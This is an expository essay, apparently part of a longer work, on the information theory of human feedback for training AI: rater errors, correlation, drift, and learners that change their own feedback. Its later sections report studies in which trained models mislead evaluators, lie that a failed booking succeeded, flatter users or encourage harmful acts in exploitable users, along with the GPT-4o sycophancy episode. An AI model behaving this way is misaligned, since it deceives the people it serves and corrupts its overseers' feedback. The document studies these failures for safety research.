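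Sometimes the feedback is unambiguous once the learner takes the rater's beliefs into account. In another example, the log shows nothing either when an installation succeeds or when the assistant skips the step. A standard learner assumes the rater knows which of these happened. With a trusting rater, it learns to skip the step, and with a suspicious one, it learns to produce long logs that the rater doesn't want to read. A learner that knows how trusting the rater is can work out the true values from the same answers.

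In four tests with simulated raters, the standard method never found the best behavior, while a method that used the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck because, according to the theory, the feedback in that test left an ambiguity. They also prove that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the values.

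Real people don't form beliefs about every detail of an episode, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of a few features that people care about. A person might approve of an episode because they believe the robot grasped the ball, when its hand was only in front of the ball. If the learner has information about that belief, it can treat the approval as approval of grasping.

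Their example of computer code shows how this could work. Suppose a rater gives a valid program 2 points and misses a security vulnerability in it. The learner has evidence that validity is worth 2 points but none about vulnerabilities, and might conclude that they are good. The rater then sees another valid program, spots its vulnerability and gives it −3 points. From this second rating, the learner can infer that a vulnerability lowers a score by 5 points and correct the first program's score from 2 to −3, even though the rater still hasn't noticed the vulnerability in that program.

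To make this correction, the learner has to know that the first program was vulnerable and that the rater missed it. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent both the features and people's beliefs about them. They prove that the model of the rater need not be exact, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Their work is theoretical, so we don't yet know whether anyone can build such a model for real raters, especially for mistakes that the developers would make too.

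### Preferences and mistakes

Correcting for a rater's mistakes requires knowing which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior alone isn't enough to identify them. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R).

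Any reward function can fit any behavior if we assume a matching planner, the process that turns a person's goals into choices. Someone who always picks long answers over short ones may want long answers and choose well, want short answers and always choose badly, or want nothing in particular and pick long answers out of habit. Asking them doesn't show which explanation is right, because their reply is more behavior that needs explaining.

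When many explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and takes only a few extra bits to describe, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

The explanation from habit, "this person just does this," is about as short as an explanation can be. Every explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior, and the explanation from habit is hardly longer. A realistic explanation would also have to specify people's biases and how strong they are, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer, though they don't prove this. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected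 how much they would pay for goods. An explanation of that behavior has to specify how much the number changed what the goods were worth to people and how much it merely distorted their choice.

If we assume nothing about the planner, then whatever policy an AI follows, some reward function that fits the observed behavior makes the AI's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

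Telling a set of values from its exact opposite takes one bit of information when both are equally likely. Even a million comparisons don't provide that bit without an assumption about how people's choices relate to their values. A modest assumption is enough, such as that people usually choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

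Particular cases are harder. If raters prefer flattering answers, they may want flattery, or the preference may be a weakness that the learner should correct for. People disagree about this, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A language model can learn from text how people usually judge such cases, but a developer who lets it rely on those judgments is making a normative assumption too.

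### A rater who always answers in reverse

Unlike random noise, systematic error need not reduce capacity. A rater who always gives the wrong answer has a capacity of 1 bit per comparison, the same as a perfect rater, because a learner that knows about the reversal can flip every answer. A learner that doesn't know about it will become increasingly certain of the wrong target.

The table shows what happens when a learner has to choose between two targets that imply opposite answers to every question. The assumed rate of random rater errors is 16 percent in each case.

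| Rater's actual answers | Capacity in bits | Learner's conclusion after many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong 16% of the time | 0.37 | The right target |
| Wrong 84% of the time | 0.37 | The wrong target |
| Always wrong | 1 | The wrong target |
| Coin flips | 0 | Either target, usually with great confidence |

In the last case, the learner mistakes chance for evidence. After 100 coin-flip answers, one option leads the other by about 8 on average. Under the learner's assumption, each answer in that lead multiplies the odds by 5.25, so a lead of 8 gives odds of more than 500,000 to 1.

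Information theorists study these cases as mismatched decoding, in which the receiver interprets the output by a fixed rule that may not suit the channel. The rule scores each pair of input and output, and the receiver picks the message whose scores have the highest product. The mismatch capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can reliably communicate with this receiver, and it can't exceed the ordinary capacity.

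Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* that, for a channel with two inputs and two outputs, a receiver gets the full capacity if it is right about the direction of the relationship between input and output, and nothing if it has the direction backwards. So a learner that thinks a rater is wrong 1 percent of the time when the true figure is 16 percent will be overconfident, but it will still rank the targets correctly if they started out equally likely.

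A learner can lose part of the information in feedback when several raters differ in reliability. Suppose one rater errs 2 percent of the time and another 30 percent, and the learner treats them as equally reliable. One answer from each can carry a total of 0.98 bits. By a formula that Scarlett and colleagues give for ordinary random codes, the learner gets only 0.73 bits, as if both raters erred 16 percent of the time. A sender could recover the loss by designing a code for this particular receiver, which raters don't do.

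A receiver may also know that a noiseless channel either copies every digit or flips every digit, without knowing which. Scarlett and colleagues point out that no fixed scoring rule works for both possibilities, although the capacity is still 1 bit per use. A more flexible receiver can reach that rate by checking whether the output matches a message either exactly or with every digit flipped. This works only if no two messages in the code are flipped versions of each other.

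With human feedback, nobody can exclude such pairs by choosing a code. If the learner considers both a target and its opposite possible, it can't tell an honest rater who holds the target from a reversed rater who holds the opposite. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. A test question with a known answer would reveal whether a consistent rater is reversed, but someone has to know that answer independently, and this knowledge serves as a normative assumption.

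There is no simple general formula for how much capacity is lost when a decoder uses a wrong model of the channel. Theorists know the mismatch capacity, the highest rate possible with such a decoder, only as an abstract limit, according to *Mismatch Capacity under Stochastic Decoding* (2026). In 1995, Vladimir Balakirsky published a proof that a simple formula was exact for all channels with two inputs. A counterexample refuted this result in 2015, and *Diagnosing the Refuted Mismatched Decoding Converse for Binary-Input Channels* (Scarlett, 2026) located the errors in the proof. In the counterexample, the formula gives about 0.1975 bits per use, but a better code achieves at least 0.1991. A decoder with the correct channel model could get 0.61 bits per use with the same mix of inputs.

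### Enough bits, or bits about the right thing

Some researchers describe the central difficulty of alignment as getting enough bits about human values to narrow the possible AI systems down to acceptable ones. Critics object that capacity is only an upper limit on what a learner can take in. A person with an excellent telephone line to someone whose language they don't know has plenty of capacity but no translation. The critics add that developers don't know how to give an advanced AI any particular goal, so learning more about which goal people want wouldn't solve the problem.

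Defenders of the first view reply that a bit about something is whatever cuts the remaining possibilities in half. By this definition, a signal that can't narrow the search for acceptable systems isn't information about human values. They accept that the difficulty is less the number of bits than getting bits that are about human values.

The mathematics partly supports this reply. A sentence carries few bits about its meaning if the listener doesn't know which of many possible languages it is in. Similarly, a rater's answer carries few bits if the learner doesn't know whether the rater is honest or always gives the opposite of the true answer. The listener therefore lacks information that a dictionary would supply.

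But the critics are right that a policy can have the information without acting on it. A policy that always does the exact opposite of what people want contains as much information about their values as one that does what they want. The bound on I(V; π) can show that a policy has too little information to be good, but a policy with enough may still pursue something else. A mild example is the models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on Claude's constitution, which learned the description without fully applying it to themselves.

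## Raters whose errors are shared, remembered or changing

So far, we have assumed that each answer has a fixed chance of being wrong, independent of the other answers. Real raters don't behave this way, even when the learner has no influence on them. Raters with the same guidelines make the same mistakes, tired raters make several mistakes in a row, and people change their minds.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into parts due to the item, the annotator's lasting knowledge and habits, and momentary conditions such as fatigue. Asking the same person again averages out only the momentary part. Asking other people also averages out personal habits. If everyone misjudges the item in the same way, asking more people doesn't help.

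### What a set of correlated labels is worth

Suppose n raters answer the same question. Write 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Over many questions, each of these numbers has variance v, and any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

variance of the average = v (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

For n* independent raters, the variance would be v/n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent labels:

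n* = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

As n grows, n* approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Labels on one question | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

At r = 0.05, averaging a million labels is no better than averaging 20 independent ones, although a correlation this small is hard to notice. If raters err 16 percent of the time, the chance that a second rater makes the same mistake as the first is 20 percent, compared with 16 percent if their errors were independent. Two raters agree 74.5 percent of the time instead of 73.1 percent. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

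A developer can avoid the limit by spreading labels over many questions, provided the errors on different questions are unrelated. This fails if, for example, the guidelines lead every rater to overvalue long answers, because the same mistake then affects every pair of answers that differ in length.

The effective number describes the variance of an average and does not determine how often a majority vote is wrong. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows this with agents who all copy one shared answer with probability r and otherwise answer independently. With r = 0.05 and a 16 percent error rate, the majority of a very large panel is wrong on 0.8 percent of questions, the ones where everyone copies a wrong answer. Other error patterns with the same average and correlation give different results. If raters err 7.8 percent of the time on half the questions and 24.2 percent on the other half,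 the majority of such a panel is always right. If raters err 60 percent of the time on 3.4 percent of questions, the majority gets all of those wrong.

In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) calculate the error that remains with unlimited voters when each voter's mistakes depend on a difficulty shared by all voters and another private to each, both normally distributed. If each voter errs 16 percent of the time, even the best rule for combining the votes is wrong 1.3 percent of the time when the shared part makes up a fifth of the variance, and 8 percent of the time when it makes up half.

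### Measured correlations

Several recent studies measured shared errors among AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different families hardly helped, since the three most correlated pairs were all from different families.

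*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten models with downloadable weights. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models supplied about two effective votes on whether an answer was right. The same panel estimated how human opinion divides on each item about as accurately as two to four randomly chosen people would. Asking one model repeatedly is even worse, according to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025).

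Kohli also estimated the figure for people by drawing ten labels per item from the human annotations. The last column of the table shows the result of the formula above for unlimited labels of the same kind.

| Labels per item | Worth in independent labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ratings by the same model (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error*) | 1.1–1.8 | 1.1–2.0 |
| 32 models (Li and colleagues) | 2.0–2.2 | 2.0–2.3 |
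| 9 models (Kohli) | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 10 people (Kohli) | 4.0–5.8 | 6–12 |

The human figures are probably too high. Kohli treated annotators as interchangeable, so the estimate leaves out any extra similarity between people who trained together or come from the same background. Because the majority's answer counted as right, a mistake that most annotators share doesn't appear as an error.

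### When agreement should lower confidence

In *JABER* (2026), Yang, Liwang and colleagues prove that if reviewers share a lasting bias, a learner that treats them as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. In their example, an annotator prefers the longer of two responses, and every reviewer who checks this choice also favors long responses.

Suppose an item's original label has an 84 percent chance of being right. Reviewers normally approve a right label 84 percent of the time and a wrong one 16 percent of the time. But the item also has a 10 percent chance of triggering a bias that makes every reviewer approve the label, right or wrong.

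| Approvals in a row | Odds that the label is right, ignoring the bias | Odds, allowing for the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 1 | 28 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 3 | 760 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 10 | 84 million to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 20 | over a quadrillion to 1 | 7 to 1 |

The first few approvals are good evidence that the label is correct. But independent reviewers would rarely approve even a correct label 20 times in a row, so a long unbroken run of approvals suggests that the reviewers share a bias towards approving. If they do, their approvals carry no information about the label, so the odds that it is correct fall back towards their starting value.

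More reviews of the same kind can't show whether a label is correct or the reviewers are biased. Yang and colleagues' system tracks both possibilities together and can request a fresh label or send the item to an arbitrator. In a test on fact-checking claims, it made no labeling errors and cost 2.7 percent less than a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. The saving is modest, and the system requires advance knowledge of how each kind of bias affects the answers.

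### Errors that come in spells

The capacity of a channel with memory is a limit over ever longer blocks:

C = limit, as n grows, of (1/n) × the largest I(X₁ … Xₙ; Y₁ … Yₙ)

Here X₁ … Xₙ are the inputs, Y₁ … Yₙ are the outputs, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the whole block of inputs. If noise flips yes/no answers regardless of what the true answers are, the formula becomes

C = 1 − h

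where h is the entropy rate of the errors. This is the average uncertainty about whether the next answer is wrong, for someone who knows which earlier answers were wrong. Such knowledge can only reduce the uncertainty, so h is at most H₂(p), where p is the average error rate. Memory in the noise can therefore raise the capacity above that of a memoryless channel with the same average error rate, and it never lowers it.

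An extreme case is a rater who answers 100 questions a day and on any given day gets either all of them right or, with a probability of 16 percent, all of them wrong. The only uncertainty is about which kind of day it is, and it amounts to 0.63 bits. The day's answers can therefore carry 99.4 bits, compared with 36.6 bits if the same share of errors were scattered at random. The earlier bound of nC, with C calculated from the average error rate, is too low for such a rater.

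The Gilbert–Elliott channel is the standard model of errors that come in bursts. It switches at random between a good state and a bad one, each a binary symmetric channel with its own error rate. If the receiver knows the current state, the capacity is the average of the two states' capacities, weighted by how often each state occurs (*Capacity Definitions for General Channels with Receiver Side Information*, 2008).

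Suppose a rater is wrong 4 percent of the time when alert and 40 percent when tired, and is tired a third of the time. The average error rate is 16 percent. An answer carries 0.76 bits when the rater is alert and 0.03 bits when the rater is tired, for an average of 0.51 bits. This is about 40 percent more than the 0.37 bits for a memoryless rater with the same average error rate.

A learner usually has to infer the rater's state from the answers, which lowers the capacity by at most the entropy rate of the switching between states. If alert spells last 200 answers on average and tired spells last 100, that rate is 0.06 bits per answer, so the capacity is still at least 0.46 bits per answer. Shorter spells are harder to detect, so the advantage shrinks.

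A learner that treats all labels as equally reliable loses this gain. An alert rater's answer multiplies the odds by 0.96/0.04 = 24, and a tired rater's by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so one alert answer should outweigh seven tired ones, but a simple vote counts them equally. Engineers sometimes give up the gain on purpose by interleaving, which means sending digits in a scrambled order so that a burst of errors is spread over the message. *Feedback Capacity of the Compound Channel* (2007) uses interleaving to show that the capacity is at least that of a memoryless channel with the same average error. A developer who shuffles a set of comparisons and discards the raters' names and the times is also interleaving, and the learner can no longer tell which answers came from a tired rater.

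To detect bad spells, the learner needs some answers it can check, which it can get, for example, by giving annotators some items twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that these repeats often give a better estimate of an annotator's quality than comparisons with an expert's labels. But repeats can't reveal a mistake that the annotator makes both times.

### Order effects and inconsistent raters

The Gilbert–Elliott model suits fatigue, which builds up regardless of the questions. Other kinds of memory depend on what the rater has just seen. One annotator who scored texts for subjectivity for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to give lower scores after several highly subjective texts. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which keeps the effect from favoring particular texts but makes annotators disagree more. A learner given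 the order could correct for part of the effect.

Anchoring pulls judgments towards a number the person has just seen. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 290 participants estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi and saw a number either before or after the other information. The average estimate covered 51 percent of the distance from that number to the true value when the number came first, and 68 percent when it came afterwards. These were factual estimates, so the size of the effect may differ for ratings of AI outputs.

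Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, 20 percent of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same greeting and reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, 16.7 percent of ratings of equivalent but differently worded requests differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one version of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and another version 0.

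The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is systematic. Averaging over many raters would remove random inconsistency, but not a systematic difference like this one. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer who filters raters by consistency may be removing lenient raters along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether such filtering improves reward models is still an open question.

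### When guidelines, raters or values change

When a developer changes the guidelines, it knows the date and can describe the change to the learner in words. Changes in a rater are harder to recognize. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrasts such as "rather than" in research papers, used labels from two annotators, and one of the labels was "annoying". Each annotator labeled 80 examples a second time without being told, and they repeated their first label 61 and 67 times. One annotator called 5.6 percent of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, which was labeled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, which looks more like a switch between two states than a gradual drift. But only two of this annotator's repeated labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is too few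 to confirm that their standard had shifted.

If the target changes, even perfect labels go out of date. Suppose the target is 1,000 yes/no values, and each has a 1 percent chance of reversing every month. A learner that knew them all and then stopped asking would still be right about 89 percent of them after a year, but it would have lost about half its information because it wouldn't know which ones had changed. After five years, it would be right about 65 percent of them and have less than 7 percent of the original information.

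New uncertainty arises at a rate of 1,000 × H₂(0.01) = 81 bits per month. Over T months, the full history of the target contains about 81T bits on top of the initial 1,000, while n comparisons per month supply at most nCT. To keep all the values right, the learner therefore needs

nC ≥ 81 bits per month

At 0.366 bits per comparison, the learner needs at least 221 comparisons every month for as long as the values keep changing. It needs fewer if it tolerates some errors.

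Engineers know this argument from controlling machines over a link with a limited data rate. Suppose a controller knows that a machine's position lies within a certain interval, and the machine's instability multiplies the length of that interval by a at every step. A message of R bits can single out one of 2ᴿ equal parts, so each step changes the length by a factor of a/2ᴿ. The uncertainty stays bounded only if

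R ≥ log₂ a

The right-hand side is the rate at which the machine creates new uncertainty. If the interval doubles at every step, the controller needs 1 bit per step. With only half a bit per step, the uncertainty grows 32-fold in ten steps, and no method of control can prevent it. Getting too few comparisons does less harm with the yes/no values, because a learner can't be more uncertain than even odds on each. Its error rate settles at some level below 50 percent.

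A receiver can be certain of staying within a fixed distance of an unstable target only if the channel's zero-error capacity is high enough. This capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can communicate with no chance of error. *Bounded State Estimation over Finite-State Channels* (2020) relates it to the rate at which uncertainty about the target grows, for channels with memory, such as those where errors come in bursts. If noise can flip any answer, the zero-error capacity is 0, so the receiver may stay close most of the time but can't be certain of always doing so.

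In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) argue that a learner in a changing environment should never count as finished. A good learner's shortfall goes to zero as it gathers information about a fixed target, but some shortfall usually remains when the target keeps changing. They also point out that it does no harm to forget information that won't be useful again. Their analysis starts from limits on computation, whereas here the limit is the supply of feedback.

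### Learning from dated comparisons

A learner that knows when people gave their answers can give more weight to recent ones. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adds this weighting to direct preference optimization, a method that skips the reward model. At the paper's usual setting, each comparison loses 5 percent of its weight per time step, so its weight halves in about 14 steps.

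The test used 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps. One reward model supplied the preferences in the early steps, and another with different preferences took over at step 51, 66 or 81. The trained language model had to predict the new preferences. The standard method did worse the later the switch came and the more preferences it reversed, because most of the training data then supported the old preferences. The discounted method was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate.

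In another test, preferences shifted gradually from survey answers in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method predicted more than 60 percent of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55 percent for the standard method. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference. When preferences didn't change, the two methods did equally well.

Drift also weakens the theoretical guarantee. For a simplified class of models and a fixed total amount of drift, Son and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Standard guarantees for fixed preferences give n^(−1/2). To halve the bound on the shortfall, a developer needs 16 times as many comparisons under drift, but only 4 times as many without it.

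All the drift in these experiments was artificial, and the right discount depends on how fast real preferences change. A developer could estimate this by repeating comparisons after different intervals. Suppose people agree with their earlier choices 73 percent of the time after a day and 68 percent after a year. If random errors are equally common throughout, the formula for agreement implies that about 11 percent of the underlying preferences reversed in between. This estimate would be too high if people remembered their answers from the day before, because memory would raise the one-day figure.

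## Learners that change the feedback they receive

Fatigue, shared guidelines and changing tastes alter the noise in human feedback whatever the learner does. The learner's own outputs can alter it too.

In Shannon's model, the receiver only has to work out which message was sent. It gains nothing from getting one symbol instead of another and has no influence on the channel. Training on rewards makes any output that earns approval more probable, even if the rater was flattered or misled. The rater reads the outputs before answering, so the outputs also affect how reliable the answers are. The channel law, meaning the probability of each answer for good and bad outputs, therefore depends on the policy.

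A policy can shift towards outputs that people judge inaccurately, even if the people don't change. It can also change what people believe or want, which may change what the policy is supposed to learn.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and raters approve 95 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the bad ones. They then approve 67.5 percent of all answers, so the uncertainty about a rating before it arrives is H₂(0.675) = 0.910 bits. Knowing whether the answer is good reduces the average uncertainty to (H₂(0.95) + H₂(0.40))/2 = 0.629 bits. The rating therefore carries 0.28 bits of information about quality.

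Now suppose training makes the answers more persuasive, with confident wording and impressive-looking evidence, but leaves their quality unchanged. Raters then approve 97 percent of the good answers and 90 percent of the bad ones. By the same calculation, a rating carries 0.347 − 0.332 = 0.015 bits.

| | Plain style | Persuasive style |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of good answers | 95% | 97% |
| Approval of bad answers | 40% | 90% |
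| Overall approval | 67.5% | 93.5% |
| Bits per rating | 0.28 | 0.015 |
| Gain in approval from making a bad answer good | 55 points | 7 points |
| Odds that an answer is good after ten independent approvals | 5,700 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Approval has risen by 26 points, so a developer who tracks only approval will think the model has improved. The reward for turning a bad answer into a good one has fallen from 55 points to 7, so further training does much less to improve quality. Ten approvals are now barely evidence that an answer is good, but a developer who still assumes the old approval rates will treat them as near-proof.

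The capacity bound still holds for a fixed target if each answer counts at the capacity the channel had when the person gave it:

I(V; π) ≤ I(V; S) + C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

A thousand ratings in the plain style and a thousand in the persuasive style together supply at most about 300 bits, hardly more than the plain-style ratings alone.

A change of style can also make ratings more informative. If clearer writing raised approval of good answers to 97 percent and left approval of bad ones at 40 percent, a rating would carry 0.32 bits.

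### Channels with an opponent

In 1960, David Blackwell, Leo Breiman and A. J. Thomasian introduced the arbitrarily varying channel, a model for noise that follows no fixed law. The channel's state can change with every use, in any pattern, and each state has its own noise. A code has to work for every sequence of states, including the one an opponent would choose to do the most damage. Engineers use the model to study jammed radio links.

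The capacity can depend on whether the sender and receiver share random numbers that the jammer can't see, which would let them keep switching codes unpredictably. Ahlswede (1978), in *Elimination of Correlation in Random Codes for Arbitrarily Varying Channels*, proved that without such a secret, the capacity is either the same as with it or zero. Csiszár and Narayan (1987), in *The Capacity of the Arbitrarily Varying Channel Revisited*, showed that it is zero exactly when the channel is symmetrizable. Seitz and Nötzel (2025), in *Detecting Symmetrizability in Physical Systems*, write this condition as

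Σₛ W(y | x, s) U(s | x′) = Σₛ W(y | x′, s) U(s | x)

for all inputs x and x′ and all outputs y. W(y | x, s) is the probability that the receiver gets y when the sender sends x and the state is s. U is the jammer's rule for choosing a state at random, given a fake input that the jammer wants to imitate. If some rule U satisfies the equation, the receiver can't tell whether the sender sent x and the jammer imitated x′, or the other way round. *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) describes the jammer's fake message as an "impostor".

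In the approval example, the inputs are "good" and "bad", and the states are the two styles. Depending on the style, raters approve good answers 95 to 97 percent of the time and bad ones 40 to 90 percent. These ranges don't overlap, so no rule satisfies the equation and the capacity stays above zero. If a persuasive style raised approval of bad answers to 95 percent, raters would approve a persuasive bad answer as often as a plain good one, which would make the channel symmetrizable and its capacity zero.

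The model applies even if the learner intends no harm. Ahlswede notes that it covers channel states that change for unknown reasons as well as those chosen by a malevolent demon. But zero capacity describes the worst case, in which a jammer tries to destroy information. Training on rewards increases approval, and it destroys information only to the extent that persuading raters is easier than improving the answers.

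Developers can imitate the shared secret by waiting until the model has answered, then choosing at random which answers an expert will examine and how. This protects the feedback only if the model can't produce bad answers that pass most of the possible checks.

### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models better at misleading people. They gave 7-billion-parameter models two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. The researchers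 knew which outputs were correct.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, automatic check with two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

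The models' correctness barely improved. If evaluators were equally likely to misjudge right and wrong programs, the information in a verdict fell from 0.10 to 0.005 bits. After one of the question-answering training runs, evaluators were right less often than chance, so a learner that treated their verdicts as correct would move towards wrong answers.

The trained models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Evaluators wrote three to five tests for a program, and the trained model's incorrect programs could pass all of them, while the original model's typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3 percent of the official tests. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which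 made evaluators rely more on their tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors in judging them.

When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

Collecting all the human feedback before training starts prevents the learner from influencing the people who give it, but it can still learn to mislead people. Wen and colleagues trained their reward models on existing judgments, and the models trained with those reward models still misled new evaluators. A reward model inherits its raters' weaknesses, which other people often share. A fixed dataset also contains no judgments of the new kinds of output that the learner starts to produce during training, and collecting fresh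 labels for them lets the learner influence its feedback again.

Another remedy is the penalty, mentioned earlier, for moving away from the original network's outputs. A common version measures the distance by relative entropy. If a policy keeps only a fraction f of the original outputs, in their original proportions, the distance is log₂ (1/f) bits. Suppose that on a hard task, one in 1,000 of the original answers is good and one in 100 is persuasive. A policy that gives only good answers is 10 bits away and raises approval from about 40 to 95 percent. A policy that gives only persuasive answers is 6.6 bits away and raises approval to about 90 percent. A limit of 7 bits would therefore allow the persuasive policy but not the good one. The penalty is smaller for kinds of answers the original network already gave more often, so it can prevent real improvement while allowing persuasion.

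### When users give the ratings

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and provided some evidence that training on human feedback contributes to this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that it is still unclear how much of the tendency comes from this training and how much from the text the models learned from beforehand.

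On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

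Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. This test relied on users' approval, as part of the training had, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too eager to please. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

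Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a ticket-booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and rated the lie highly. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted to hear that these were acceptable. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

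Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and treat them differently, while giving everyone else appropriate answers. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none of these users. An average over all users would hardly reveal the problem either. In the approval example, if the information in ratings from 2 percent of users fell from 0.28 to 0.015 bits and the rest stayed the same, the average would only fall to 0.276 bits.

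Two countermeasures had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data, up to 75 percent of the total, improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. The researchers also had a second model remove conversations it considered harmful. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

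Paid annotators are harder to exploit than users because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general, as the models studied by Wen and colleagues did. But annotators can't tell the model what a particular user wants.

The simulated users were also language models, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful answers. The experiments show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit users who reward such answers, but not how common these users are among real people.

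### Preferences that the learner can influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models systems that can change what people want. In one example, a recommendation system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. The total reaches +100 by the third step, so a system scored on the sum of Bob's approval at each moment does best by converting him, although he didn't want this at the start.

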